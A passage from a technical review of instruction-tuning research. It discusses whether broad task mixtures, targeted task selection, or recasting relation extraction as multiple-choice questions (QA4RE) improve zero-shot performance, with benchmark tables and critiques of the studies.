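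| Held-out task | Before dialogue tuning | After dialogue tuning | With 5,000 examples of each test task added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most relevant of four replies | 22.2 | 66.7 | 90.7 |
| Choosing the answer to a question | 58.5 | 59.5 | 83.3 |
| Checking a reply against evidence | 33.7 | 35.6 | 77.4 |
| Relation classification | 6.3 | 17.8 | 62.7 |

The larger model, with 3 billion parameters, went from 1.3 to 6.4 on relation classification. In their discussion, Gupta and colleagues count relation classification among the tasks on which their models did about three times better than the base models, but in their limitations they list it as a task on which instruction tuning brought no significant zero-shot improvement. Both descriptions are fair, since the scores rose a lot in relative terms but remained very low. After broad training, the smaller model still got more than four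 in five relations wrong, and the larger one more than nine in ten.

Part of the improvement may come from the model learning to choose from the listed answers, which is part of following instructions but does not help it tell a sibling from a colleague. Across the classification tasks, the smaller model gave an answer that was not on the list 10 per cent of the time before dialogue tuning and 2.5 per cent after it. The instructions also made little difference to relation classification, where a version trained without them still scored 15.1. On choosing a reply, that version scored only 23.0, against 66.7 with instructions.

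Gupta and colleagues plotted average accuracy on these four tasks against the number of training tasks. Accuracy rose steeply up to 20 or 25 tasks and slowly after that. In the table, the average goes from 30.2 to 44.9, and three-quarters of that increase comes from choosing a reply, which is a multiple-choice task. Accuracy on two of the other three tasks barely changed. The researchers suggest that relation classification and evidence checking were hard because the training set had nothing similar.

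Adding only 100 examples of each test task to training raised accuracy on relation classification by about 10 points, to 28.0. This gain was nearly as large as the 11.5 points the smaller model had gained from the whole dialogue mixture.

### When instructions add nothing

Training on a wide range of tasks also failed to help on some tasks that are common in language research. On seven commonsense and coreference datasets (coreference means working out what a pronoun or phrase refers to), FLAN beat its base model on only three. Many of these tasks ask the model to finish a sentence, which the base model was already trained to do. Wei and colleagues conclude that instructions are largely redundant in such cases.

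Webson and colleagues followed this up on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test on which T0 had scored lower than GPT-3. When they removed the instructions from the prompt, T0's median accuracy rose from 33.65 to 57.93 per cent. The same change made no real difference on Winogrande, a coreference test. At least on HellaSwag, T0 had done poorly because of how the prompt presented the task.

Iyer and colleagues report an even sharper contrast on StoryCloze, in which the model picks the right ending for a short story. With the prompts that OPT's developers had used, instruction tuning barely changed the 175-billion-parameter model's score, from 82.9 to 83.3. With a varied set of prompts from T0's collection, it raised the score from 57.0 to 95.0. Much of this apparent gain in ability came from removing the base model's trouble with unfamiliar wording. Tuning also helped beyond that, since 95.0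 is well above the base model's best score of 82.9. But the size of the benefit depended mostly on the prompt, and an experiment with a single prompt would have missed it or greatly overstated it.

### Task diversity in work from 2025 and 2026

Later research has re-examined what "diverse" means, often with small models and artificial tasks. In these experiments, a model has to infer a rule, such as a linear relationship between numbers, from examples in its prompt. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) confirms across several kinds of task that models trained on few rules behave as if they had memorised them, while models trained on many apply a general method, as the breadth view predicts.

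How widely the rules are spread matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats each linear rule as a point on a sphere and trains models on rules from a cap around one pole. Models trained on a small cap learned a specialised solution that failed outside it. Once the cap extended about 120 degrees from the pole, models could also handle rules near the opposite pole. A thousand rules from a narrow region would therefore be less useful than a smaller set spread widely. That would explain why the many tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, several of which share source datasets, helped less on MMLU than FLAN's 62 datasets, although differences in prompt style could also explain it.

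*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) makes a stronger case for breadth. Its analysis shows that diverse training can let a model generalise to tasks that had zero probability of appearing in its training data. The model first learns the structure that the tasks share, then learns what is distinctive about each one much faster. Experiments with transformers like GPT-2 agreed with the theory. The result depends on the tasks sharing structure, which these artificial problems do by design. Nobody has an equivalent measure of how much structure relation extraction shares with translation or summarisation.

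Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DIVE*, trained language models to use software tools, drawing on 373 tools in five domains. Adding variety consistently improved results on unfamiliar tasks and tools more than adding data did, even with a quarter as much data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that models trained on puzzles such as the box-pushing game Sokoban handled new versions of the instructions much better when the wording of the training prompts was varied. In both cases the model still faced a familiar kind of problem, either calling tools or solving the same puzzle, so neither result shows that variety is enough for a type of task that training left out.

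*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) comes closest to testing that, with a model tuned on FLAN's data. It compared the model's scores on four tasks from the training set, three related tasks, and six that fit none of FLAN's clusters, after subtracting the score expected from guessing on each task. The model did worst on the last six. These included school mathematics and keeping track of shuffled objects, which may be harder tasks, so distance from the training data is not the only possible explanation. However, a further comparison based on how close each task was to the training clusters found that closeness had a consistent effect. Together with the results on word analogy and relation classification, this supports a narrower claim than FLAN's first results suggested. Broad training helps with new tasks that resemble something in the mixture, but adding more tasks is not enough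 by itself to make a model capable of a very different type of task.

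## The view that the choice of training tasks decides what transfers

Broad training did little for word analogy or for relation classification in dialogue. One possible reason is that some training tasks help a given held-out task a lot, while others make no difference and a few make it worse, and these differences are lost when results are averaged over many training tasks. If so, relation extraction does poorly because the public mixtures have too few tasks that help it or too many that interfere with it, and adding tasks indiscriminately won't fix either problem.

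To use this idea, researchers have to find out which tasks help. They call the tasks they train on "sources" and the task they want to improve the "target". One way to choose sources is to take those whose text most resembles the target's, which requires little or no training. The other is to train on a source and check whether the target's score goes up or down. A similarity score is the same whichever task is the source, and it cannot show that training on one task harms another.

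### Models trained on a single task

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, trained 296 models, each on a single prompt from T0's training set. They compared these models with T0-3B, which has the same 3-billion-parameter base model but was trained on all the prompts. On 11 held-out datasets, seven of the 296 beat T0-3B. The best was trained on a prompt for Cosmos QA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, and averaged 54.6, compared with 51.4 for T0-3B.

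This comparison overstates the winning model's lead, because the researchers picked that model by its scores on the same 11 datasets. On 13 other tasks, from BIG-bench, its lead was 1.3 points. The remaining 289 models did worse than T0-3B, so training on a single task picked at random is a poor substitute for training on a broad mixture.

Still, the kind of training task mattered a great deal. Training on multiple-choice question answering generally worked best, probably because all 11 test datasets also involve choosing an answer. A model trained to summarise dialogues did best on eight tasks that involve writing text, but scored nine points below T0-3B on the 11 datasets.

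### Choosing several sources for one target

Kim, Asai and colleagues (2023), in *TaskWeb*, measured how training on one task affects performance on another, in about 25,000 experiments on 22 tasks. They trained a small model on the first task and then on 1,000 examples of the second, and compared it with a model trained only on those 1,000 examples. Of 210 pairs, the two tasks helped each other or harmed each other in only 97, so the fact that one task helps another is little evidence of whether the second helps the first.

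They then chose five sources for each of 11 targets, assuming only 32 examples of each target were available. They estimated each source's effect on a target by combining its measured effects on other tasks with those tasks' similarity to the target.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Matters, a Simple yet Effective Task Selection Approach in Instruction Tuning*, chose training tasks only by how similar their instructions were to the target task's. Their program turns each instruction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the five of T0's 35 training tasks with the closest instructions. Both groups trained the same 3-billion-parameter base model and tested it zero-shot on the same 11 datasets.

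| Training tasks | Kim and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen for the target | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Five at random | 50.5 | 43.9 |
| All 21 other tasks in the study | 58.2 | – |
| T0-3B, trained on all of T0's tasks | 52.9 | 50.9 |

Models trained on five random tasks did worse than T0-3B in both studies, so the gain came from the choice of tasks, not from having fewer of them. The 8-point lead over T0-3B in the first column is inflated because, when the target was an entailment dataset, other entailment datasets stayed among the possible sources, whereas T0 never trained on entailment. The 2.5-point lead across all 21 tasks is a fairer measure. Lee and colleagues used only T0's own training tasks, so their 7-point lead does not have this problem. But both groups trained a separate model for each target, while T0-3B is one model for all of them.

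Adding more sources eventually lowered the scores. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the average rose from 54.3 with one source to 60.7 with five, then fell to 58.2 with all 21. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the average fell after five of T0's 35 tasks, and after 70 of the 756 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. Scores in the breadth experiments mostly kept rising for much longer, but those experiments added tasks without regard to the target. Kim, Lee and their colleagues added the most promising tasks first, so the later ones were the least likely to help.

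Choosing tasks by instruction also worked about as well as choosing them by measured effect, which averaged 57.9 in the same comparison. But choosing by instruction depends on instructions that describe their tasks accurately, so the researchers first had to remove T0's reversed prompts and standardise the placeholders in the rest. Without that cleaning, a simpler version of their program averaged 50.7 instead of 55.7 and lost its lead over T0-3B.

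### Eight task types from one set of papers

In all these studies each source is a separate dataset, so a source might help because of the kind of task it is or because of its subject matter. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026), by Siboni and Rostami, largely removes this ambiguity. The researchers took 110 scientific papers on motor control and had GPT-5-mini turn passages from them into eight types of task:

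- filling in a missing word or phrase
- multiple choice with one right answer
- multiple choice with several right answers
- matching terms to definitions
- writing definitions
- explaining causes
- answering multi-hop questions, which require combining two pieces of evidence
- criticising a study's methods

They withheld the target from training and trained on different combinations of the other types. Every run used 6,000 examples, split equally among the sources, so adding one type meant fewer examples of the rest. They did 751 runs on five sizes of Qwen3 and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Some runs used a second corpus, which consisted of abstracts on cancer immunotherapy. The main targets were causal explanations, multi-hop questions and critiques, on which the two largest models scored below 22 per cent before this training.

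To summarise the results, Siboni and Rostami fitted a simple additive model for each target:

y_T(M) = μ_T + Σ β_(S→T) z_S + ε

y_T(M) is the accuracy on target T after training on a mixture of the sources in set M. The constant μ_T is a starting level estimated for each target. For each possible source S, z_S is 1 if the mixture includes S and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β_(S→T) is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from including S while the total number of examples stays the same. The sum runs over all possible sources, and ε is the error left after accounting for the other terms.

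The researchers call the coefficients for all pairs of task types a transfer map. They usually report each coefficient relative to the average across sources for the same target. The table gives the effects on multi-hop questions for Qwen3-32B. The average effect was −0.17, which is the difference between the first and second columns of numbers.

| Source | Compared with an average source | Effect of adding it |
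|---|---|---|
| Definitions | +5.27 | +5.10 |
| Causal explanations | +2.55 | +2.38 |
| Missing words | +1.27 | +1.10 |
| Matching terms | +0.75 | +0.58 |
| Multiple choice, one answer | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| Multiple choice, several answers | −0.09 | −0.26 |
| Critiques | −9.72 | −9.89 |

The selection rule keeps every source with a positive effect and drops the rest. Here it drops critiques and both kinds of multiple choice, whose effects total −10.35, so the model predicts a 10.35-point gain in accuracy over a mixture of all seven sources. The prediction Siboni and Rostami recorded before the test runs was slightly lower, at 9.92 points, because it came from a fit that also counted repeated runs. The actual gain averaged 11.89 points over three pairs of runs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 7 to 17.

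Accuracy on multi-hop questions was 20 per cent without this training, 22 per cent after training on all seven sources and 34 per cent after training on the selected four. Almost all of the predicted gain comes from dropping critiques. The two multiple-choice types that were also dropped have effects close to zero, so keeping them would probably have given nearly the same gain.

Across the eight tests in which the rule dropped at least one source, the recorded predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 points for predicting no change. Six of the eight selected mixtures beat the full mixture. The other two, both for causal explanations, did slightly worse, but the differences were within the range of chance.

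The accuracy figures need some caution. A program counted a written answer as correct if it was similar enough to a reference answer written by GPT-5-mini. When Siboni and Rostami looked only at one-sentence answers, to rule out an effect of answer format, the two largest gains remained but two others disappeared or reversed. The effects also combine the choice of sources with the number of examples from each, because a model gets about 857 examples of each type with seven sources and 1,500 with four.

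### Effects that run one way

The same experiments show that two tasks can affect each other in opposite ways. On Qwen3-32B, replacing an average source with definitions raised multi-hop accuracy by 5.3 points, but adding multi-hop questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9. Such clear reversals were uncommon, occurring in three of the 28 pairs on Qwen3-32B, four on Mistral and none on the second corpus. More often, the two effects differed in size. For example, multi-hop questions raised accuracy on causal explanations by 10.7 points relative to an average source, while causal explanations raised multi-hop accuracy by only 2.6.

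These results do not explain what makes a source harmful. Critiques have the longest reference answers, averaging 37 words, but definitions (32 words) and multi-hop questions (35 words) are nearly as long and are among the most helpful sources. Training order can also matter. On the 4-billion-parameter model, multi-hop accuracy was 9.6 points higher when definitions came after critiques than when the same examples were in the reverse order. The transfer map predicted the direction of the effect of order for only one of the five source pairs in the main test, so it does not work as a general guide to order.

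A source that harms one target may help another. Critiques badly hurt multi-hop questions but improved definitions by 0.7 points relative to an average source. On average, a mixture selected for one target scored 2.4 points lower than the full mixture on the other tasks. A mixture for general use therefore can't simply drop every task that harms some target.

### Why a rising curve does not show that more tasks are better

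The case for breadth relies heavily on curves that rise with the number of training tasks. Siboni and Rostami tested how well that number predicts accuracy on mixtures left out of the fit. On Qwen3-32B, which sources were present explained 0.768 of the variance in a target's accuracy, while a linear fit to the number of sources explained 0.114. On Mistral, the figures were 0.746 and 0.003.

They also prove, in Lemma 1, that no amount of data from such experiments can separate a benefit of mixture size from the average effect of the sources. The size of a mixture, d, is the sum of the z_S values, because each source counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if not. Suppose that each source also adds a bonus of γ points just for making the mixture larger. If the bonus is cut by c and every source's own effect is raised by c, the prediction for every mixture stays the same, because a mixture of d sources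 loses c × d points of bonus and gains c × d points from its sources.

In a made-up example with three tasks, task A adds 4 points, B adds 1, and C takes away 2, with no bonus for the number of tasks. The average gain is then 1 point for mixtures of one task, 2 points for mixtures of two, and 3 points for all three, so it rises by the average of the three effects with each added task. Yet A and B without C would gain 5 points, two more than all three. Effects of +3, 0 and −3 with a bonus of 1 point per task would give the same scores, and C would still be worth dropping.

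The second part of the lemma generalizes this. If every source appears equally often at each mixture size, the slope of the curve equals the average effect of the sources. In the actual runs, the slope and the average effect agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 across 12 combinations of model, corpus and target. On Qwen3-32B, the slope ranged from a gain of 2.9 points per added type for causal explanations to a loss of 0.8 for definitions.

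This limits what we can infer from the breadth experiments. Adding clusters to FLAN, as Wei and colleagues did, or hundreds of tasks, as Wang and colleagues did, raised scores on average. But the curves don't show that each task helped, or that the full mixture was best for any one target. Interference would also explain why word analogy got worse when Iyer and colleagues added task categories.

Much of the case for breadth still holds. A positive average effect is a good reason to add tasks when nobody knows which tasks users will bring, because there is then no single target to select for. Variety may also have a benefit of its own, since the lemma shows only that these curves cannot isolate one. The lemma doesn't apply to experiments that kept the tasks the same and removed the instructions or varied their wording. And Siboni and Rostami never combined more than seven sources, so their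 measurements are little evidence about the effect of going from 100 tasks to 1,000.

### When similarity is a poor guide

Siboni and Rostami also compared their selected mixtures with mixtures of the same number of sources chosen by similarity. For multi-hop questions and critiques on the motor-control papers, the similarity mixtures scored 3.1 to 9.7 points lower. On both large models, the similarity mixture for critiques included multi-hop questions, the source that harmed critiques most. A method that ranked sources by how well each worked alone came within 2.7 points of the transfer map on the same papers. They ran each mixture only once, so only the larger gaps mean much.

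The result does not necessarily contradict the success of choosing by instruction, because the two methods compare different things. Siboni and Rostami compared questions and answers, which all came from the same papers and so shared much of their vocabulary. When Lee and colleagues compared examples as well as instructions, their average dropped from 55.7 to 50.6. Similar examples are therefore weak evidence that one task will help another, while similar instructions may be better evidence, at least when the tasks come from varied datasets.

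Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, found a similar problem with choosing individual examples. They sorted a large pool of training data into ten bands by distance from the target, then trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each. Distance measured by text similarity hardly predicted the model's error on the target, and sometimes the farthest band gave the lowest error. Distance did predict error when they compared gradients, which indicate how training on an example would change the model.

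However, lower error did not always bring better test results. In four of five tests, the closest band by text similarity outperformed the closest band by gradient. With larger selections of up to 10,000 examples, random selection often matched or outperformed popular methods. Careful selection thus seems to help mainly when training data is scarce, and even then not for every target.

### Learning the proportions during training

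A mixture can include a task at a lower rate instead of leaving it out entirely. Kadasi and colleagues partially tested whether this helps by developing ADAPT, a method that adjusts the rates during training. They compared it with the two fixed rules, uniform sampling and sampling by size, on 11 separate benchmarks, using three small models and three token budgets.

One of the two fixed rules had the best average in five of the nine settings, and ADAPT in the other four. The gaps were mostly 0.3 points or less. On Llama 3.2 1B with the largest budget, for instance, sampling by size averaged 16.46 and ADAPT 16.40. ADAPT's clearest advantage was that it matched the lowest validation error of the fixed mixtures with 4 to 38 per cent of the tokens.

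The learned proportions were close to uniform, which helps explain the small differences. Kadasi and colleagues calculate an effective number of tasks, 1 / Σp², where p is each task's share of the sampling. This number is 20 if all twenty types have the same share and 1 if one type has all of it. It was 19.7 in the one setting for which they report it, and 18.4 even without the term that discourages concentration.

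These results are only weak evidence against the importance of task choice. ADAPT does not use any held-out target, so a difficult training task could get a larger share even if it interferes with the task someone wants to improve.

### What this implies for relation extraction

None of these studies used relation extraction as a target, so nobody knows which task types help it or which interfere. The existing transfer maps cannot supply this information. The maps for Qwen3-32B and Mistral agreed well on the motor-control papers, with a correlation of 0.88, but their correlations with the map for the immunotherapy abstracts were only 0.55 and 0.28. The immunotherapy corpus was much smaller, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a map from one narrow set of papers is unlikely to apply to a mixture like FLAN.

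Siboni and Rostami also started from models that were already instruction-tuned. The target was missing from the last 6,000 examples, but the models may well have been trained on similar tasks earlier. The experiments therefore measure how further training changes an existing ability, not how a base model learns a type of task it has never been trained on.

A transfer map for relation extraction would take little compute. For the 32-billion-parameter model, a reduced design with 24 runs took about 22 hours on one high-end processor and recovered 96 per cent of the full design's gain. The training tasks selected for that model also beat the full mixture in 11 of 12 comparisons on smaller versions, so researchers could probably do much of the mapping on a small model.

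Such an experiment would also help test the alignment hypothesis. If question answering teaches a model to recognise relations, removing it from the mixture should lower relation-extraction scores even with the plain prompt. If it mainly makes the multiple-choice format familiar, scores should fall much more with the recast prompt than with the plain one.

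## The view that rare tasks should be recast as common ones

Adding training tasks or choosing them more carefully requires retraining the model, which few users can do. Recasting changes only the prompt.

Recasting tasks is older than instruction tuning. Several groups did it between 2017 and 2021, mostly because their models could not take the tasks in any other form.

### Earlier systems

*Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) turned relations into questions. The relation "educated at", for example, became "Where did x study?", and the model either copied the answer from the sentence or reported that there was none. Online workers wrote and checked the questions for about $1,250, which yielded 1,192 templates for 120 relations. On relations missing from its training data, the model reached an F1 of 41.1, compared with 4.3 for a version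 that received each relation as a code number.

Most of that difference came from describing the relation in words at all. A version given only the relation's name scored 33.4, and one trained on a single question per relation scored 33.9. Training on several phrasings of each question raised the score to 39.6, and asking three questions about each test sentence added the rest.

*Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?* cites work by Levy and colleagues as a successful transfer from SQuAD, a large reading-comprehension dataset. But Levy and colleagues trained their model on relation data converted into questions. Their result shows that a model can generalise from some relations to others, not that it can transfer a skill learned on ordinary questions.

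McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *The Natural Language Decathlon*, came closer to testing such a transfer. They recast ten tasks, including the relation data from 2017, as questions about a passage. Their final model scored 15.6 on unseen relations after training on relation data alone, 28.0 after training on all ten tasks together, and 34.7 after training on SQuAD first and then on all ten. Training on other tasks, and on question answering in particular, therefore helped with relations.

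Sharing a format did not help most of the other tasks. Without an initial period of training on SQuAD, eight of the ten tasks did worse under joint training than on their own, and the translation score fell from 25.5 to 16.1. The only other task to improve was working out who did what to whom in a sentence, which the model also answers mainly by copying words from the passage. Sharing a format seems to help when the tasks are already alike.

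In *UnifiedQA*, Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) combined four formats of question answering, and recast no other tasks: copying an answer from a passage, writing one freely, multiple choice, and yes or no. One of their experiments is still among the best evidence that an unfamiliar format can keep a model from showing a skill it has. Their 11-billion-parameter model answered 90.2 per cent of BoolQ questions correctly when its training included BoolQ, the only yes/no dataset in the mixture, and 8.3 per cent when it did not.

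Answering yes or no at random would have scored about 50 per cent, so the model must usually have given some other kind of answer. Its scores on the other datasets barely changed, which suggests that it could still read the passages. But after training mostly on questions with four options, the model also did well on questions with five or eight, so the format did not have to match exactly.

In *Adapting Language Models for Zero-shot Learning by Meta-tuning*, Zhong, Lee and colleagues (2021) converted 43 classification datasets to a single format, yes/no questions. They used 441 questions, such as "Is this a spam?" They tested each dataset with a model that had not trained on any dataset they judged similar. The model beat a UnifiedQA model of the same size by 3.3 points on a measure of how often a model ranks a "yes" example above a "no" example.

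A version trained on the yes/no questions without pretraining did no better than guessing. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned how to do these tasks in pretraining, and that the later tuning taught it to apply what it had learned. The alignment hypothesis rests on much the same assumption about relation extraction.

Sainz, Lopez de Lacalle and colleagues (2021), in *Label Verbalization and Entailment for Effective Zero- and Few-Shot Relation Extraction*, recast relation extraction as entailment so that they could use existing entailment models. They call a familiar task used in this way a pivot task. They spent at most 15 minutes per relation writing templates, about ten and a half hours in all. With those templates and a small labelled sample for setting the threshold, a RoBERTa entailment model scored 55.6 on TACRED. An ordinary RoBERTa classifier needed training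 on about 6,800 labelled examples to reach 55.1.

Their DeBERTa-XLarge model scored 53.0 with the default threshold of 0.5 and 62.8 after they tuned the threshold on about two examples per relation. The entailment model that averaged 50.1 in the 2023 comparison is the same system with the default threshold.

The DeBERTa system's weak point was detecting whether a sentence stated any of the listed relations, where its F1 was only 59.5. When a sentence did state one, the system identified the right relation 85.6 per cent of the time. The researchers also tried adding a statement that the two things "are not related" and treating it like any other relation. With RoBERTa, this gave an F1 of 30.1, against 45.7 with the threshold.

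Recasting remains a standard way to handle relations that a system was not trained on. *GLiNER-Relex* (2026), which presents a system for finding names and relations together, lists reading comprehension, entailment and multiple choice among existing methods for this.

### The alignment hypothesis

Earlier models could handle a few answer formats at most. To extract relations with an entailment model, researchers have to phrase the task as entailment. An instruction-tuned model can also take a prompt that asks for the relations directly, so recasting is optional. Researchers can therefore test the same model with both prompts and measure the difference.

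In 2023, Zhang and colleagues recast relation extraction as a more common task to test an explanation for why instruction-tuned models do it badly. According to this explanation, relation extraction was rare in instruction tuning, but the models still have the skill and will use it if the prompt is in a format that was common in their training.

These claims are separate, and the earlier work supports some better than others. The BoolQ result makes it plausible that a format can block a skill, and the experiments with yes/no questions and entailment make it plausible that the model has the skill. The claim about rarity has much less support. GPT-3 was already weak at relation extraction as a base model, before any instruction tuning could have underrepresented the task.

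### How QA4RE builds a question

QA4RE, the method that Zhang and colleagues designed to test the hypothesis, turns a labelled sentence into a multiple-choice question in four steps. For the sentence about Amanda Knox of Seattle, they are:

1. Remove the relations that do not fit the two types of thing. Knox is a person and Seattle is a city, so "country of headquarters" goes, because people don't have headquarters. City of birth, city of death and city of residence remain.
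2. Insert the two names into the template for each remaining relation. City of residence becomes "Amanda Knox lives in the city Seattle".
3. Add a none-of-the-above option in the same style: "Amanda Knox has no known relations to Seattle".
4. Put a letter before each option and ask which one can be inferred from the sentence. The right answer is C, which stands for city of residence.

The model sees all the options at once and answers in a single pass, whereas the entailment method needs one pass per statement.

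Several choices make the comparison with the plain prompt fairer. The plain prompt also lists only the relations that fit the two types, so the filter in the first step cannot explain a difference between the prompts. Zhang and colleagues took the templates from earlier research, settled the wording of both prompts using text-davinci-002 and 250 development examples from TACRED, and kept that wording for every model and dataset.

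For three of the OpenAI models, including text-davinci-003, they also restricted the output to the listed labels or letters. This largely rules out the failure seen on BoolQ, where the model gave answers of the wrong kind. If the plain prompt hurts text-davinci-003's performance, it must do so by leading the model to choose the wrong label. They describe no such restriction for FLAN-T5, so some of its errors with the plain prompt could be answers that match no label.

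### Results on the four benchmarks

To limit the cost of OpenAI's models, Zhang and colleagues tested 1,000 random examples from each benchmark. The table shows how many F1 points each model gained or lost with multiple choice instead of the plain prompt.

| Model | TACRED | TACREV | Re-TACRED | SemEval | Average F1, plain to multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | +11.3 | +8.4 | +5.9 | +7.3 | 47.6 to 55.8 |
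| text-davinci-002 | +3.1 | +5.5 | +0.6 | +1.5 | 43.2 to 45.9 |
| ChatGPT (March 2023) | −0.7 | +4.3 | +7.2 | +12.9 | 40.1 to 46.0 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | +4.6 | +2.6 | +12.1 | +14.9 | 46.5 to 55.1 |
| FLAN-T5 XL | +2.7 | −2.2 | +20.2 | +10.1 | 46.6 to 54.3 |

The sixth model in the main comparison, code-davinci-002, gained 4.1 points on average. Across the six models and four benchmarks, recasting raised the score in 22 of 24 cases. Zhang and colleagues tested the older text-davinci-001 separately, and it did worse with recasting.

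Some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. Only about one in five TACRED sentences expresses a listed relation, so a sample of 1,000 contains around 200 of them. But Zhang and colleagues also ran the FLAN-T5 models on the full test sets. XXL's average gain there was 8.7 points, compared with 8.6 on the samples, so sampling error does not explain the improvement for that model, at least.

The gain varied a lot between benchmarks, even between versions of the same one. FLAN-T5 XL gained 20 points on Re-TACRED but lost two on TACREV, so its average gain of 7.7 points is a weak predictor of its gain on a new dataset.

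Three of the six models, text-davinci-003 and both versions of FLAN-T5, also beat the entailment model's average of 50.1. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the first time a large language model had clearly beaten the small ones at zero-shot relation extraction, though nearly all of the lead comes from one benchmark.

| Lead over DeBERTa-XLarge, with multiple choice | TACRED | TACREV | Re-TACRED | SemEval |
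|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | +4.3 | +2.2 | −3.1 | +19.6 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | −0.6 | −2.9 | +3.0 | +20.4 |

With recasting, text-davinci-003 leads DeBERTa by about one point on average across the three versions of TACRED, and FLAN-T5 XXL is level with it. Recasting therefore improved the large models enough to match the small one on TACRED, but it did not put them clearly ahead. On SemEval, both large models had already beaten DeBERTa with the plain prompt. SemEval does not provide types for the two entities, so every method has to choose among all 19 labels, which DeBERTa does poorly.

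Tuning the entailment system's threshold on a few labelled examples raised its TACRED score to 62.8, above the 59.4 that text-davinci-003 reached with multiple choice. The two figures come from different test samples, and the tuned version is not strictly zero-shot, but most users could easily collect two examples per relation.

### How the answers changed

Measured by precision and recall, text-davinci-003 and FLAN-T5 XXL improved in opposite ways. The table converts their TACRED results into approximate counts, assuming that exactly 200 of the 1,000 sentences state a listed relation.

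| Model and prompt | Relations named | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, plain | 373 | 138 | 235 |
| text-davinci-003, multiple choice | 330 | 157 | 173 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL, plain | 184 | 96 | 88 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL, multiple choice | 408 | 166 | 242 |

With the plain prompt, text-davinci-003 named far too many relations. With multiple choice, it named fewer and was more accurate. FLAN-T5 XXL missed half of the relations with the plain prompt. With multiple choice, it found most of them but also produced many more false positives, so its F1 on TACRED rose by less than five points.

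For FLAN-T5, the recall figures are good evidence that the skill was present. Given readable options, the XXL model picked the right relation in 83 per cent of the sentences that stated one, up from 48 per cent. The type filter makes the choice easier, since it often leaves only a few options. But recall also rose from 29 to 48 per cent on SemEval, where there is no filter.

Some of FLAN-T5's predictions that were scored as wrong on TACRED may have been correct. On Re-TACRED, which has corrected labels, the XXL model's precision stayed at 56.6 while its recall rose from 54.0 to 82.9. The better labels would explain part of the contrast between the two test sets, which also differ in other ways.

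Zhang and colleagues examined none-of-the-above more closely for text-davinci-003. They reduced the TACRED answers to two, some listed relation or none, and scored the model on that choice alone:

| Method | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, plain | 72.8 | 69.5 |
| text-davinci-003, multiple choice | 78.4 | 74.8 |
| DeBERTa-XLarge, entailment | 75.6 | 72.3 |

The micro-F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because micro-F1 over both answers equals accuracy, and always answering none-of-the-above would score about 79. The same strategy would score only about 44 on macro-F1. The rise in macro-F1 from 69.5 to 74.8 is therefore a better sign that the model got better at telling the two cases apart.

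It did this with an ordinary none-of-the-above option and no threshold. A similar statement had worked badly in the entailment system of Sainz and colleagues. One likely reason is that an entailment model scores each statement alone, so it scores "not related" without comparing it to the other options. In a multiple-choice question, the model can compare them directly.

### The wording of the options

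Templates may be a weak point, because different people will write them differently. Zhang and colleagues compared four sets of templates on TACRED. The examples below are for the relation between an organisation and its senior staff.

| Template style | text-davinci-003, multiple choice | DeBERTa-XLarge, entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete roles, such as chairman, president or director | 56.6 | 55.0 |
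| A general description, "a high level member of" | 59.4 | 49.4 |
| The label's words in a stock sentence: the relation between the two "is top members or employees" | 48.7 | 17.1 |
| The label's words placed between the two names | 50.1 | 36.6 |

With the plain prompt, text-davinci-003 scored 48.1. It scored higher with all four sets of templates, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that QA4RE is robust to the wording. It is more robust than the entailment model, DeBERTa, which lost 38 points between its best and worst templates, while text-davinci-003 lost 11.

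Compared with the plain prompt, carefully written templates gained 8.5 to 11.3 points, while templates made from the label's own words gained only 0.6 and 2.0. All four versions asked a multiple-choice question and expected a letter, so the familiar format by itself contributed little on this dataset. Most of the improvement came only when a person had written the options in good English.

Readable wording wasn't enough either, since adding the same templates to the plain prompt as explanations made little consistent difference. The gain seems to come from combining readable wording with a multiple-choice question, so that each option is a plain statement about the two named things. This test covered one model and one dataset, so the balance between wording and format could be different elsewhere.

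### With a few labelled examples

Many users who need relation extraction can label a few sentences themselves. Zhang and colleagues therefore prompted text-davinci-003 with examples drawn from a set of four labelled sentences for each TACRED relation. The prompt could fit only some of them, so the researchers used a small development set to decide whether to show one, two or five at a time. They repeated the test with three different sets of examples and averaged the results.

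| Method | No examples | Four per relation |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, plain | 48.1 | 46.2 |
| text-davinci-003, multiple choice | 59.4 | 62.0 |
| DeBERTa-XLarge, entailment, concrete templates | 55.0 | 64.2 |
| DeBERTa-XLarge, entailment, general templates | 49.4 | 51.2 |
| RoBERTa-large, ordinary training | – | 9.0 |

The examples helped with the multiple-choice prompt and slightly hurt with the plain one. This is some evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, because if the plain prompt fails only because its format is unfamiliar, a few solved examples in that format should help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the examples may instead have biased the model towards the relations they happened to show. This is quite possible, since each prompt had at most five examples, chosen at random.

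Four examples per relation were also enough for the entailment model to regain the lead, at 64.2 against 62.0. It was trained further on them, whereas text-davinci-003 only had them in its prompt. But the entailment model's results were erratic. With its better templates, it fell to 58.7 at 16 examples per relation and recovered to 65.7 at 32. Recasting for a large model is most useful when there are no labelled examples, or when nobody has found good templates for the entailment model.

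### FLAN-T5 from 80 million to 11 billion parameters

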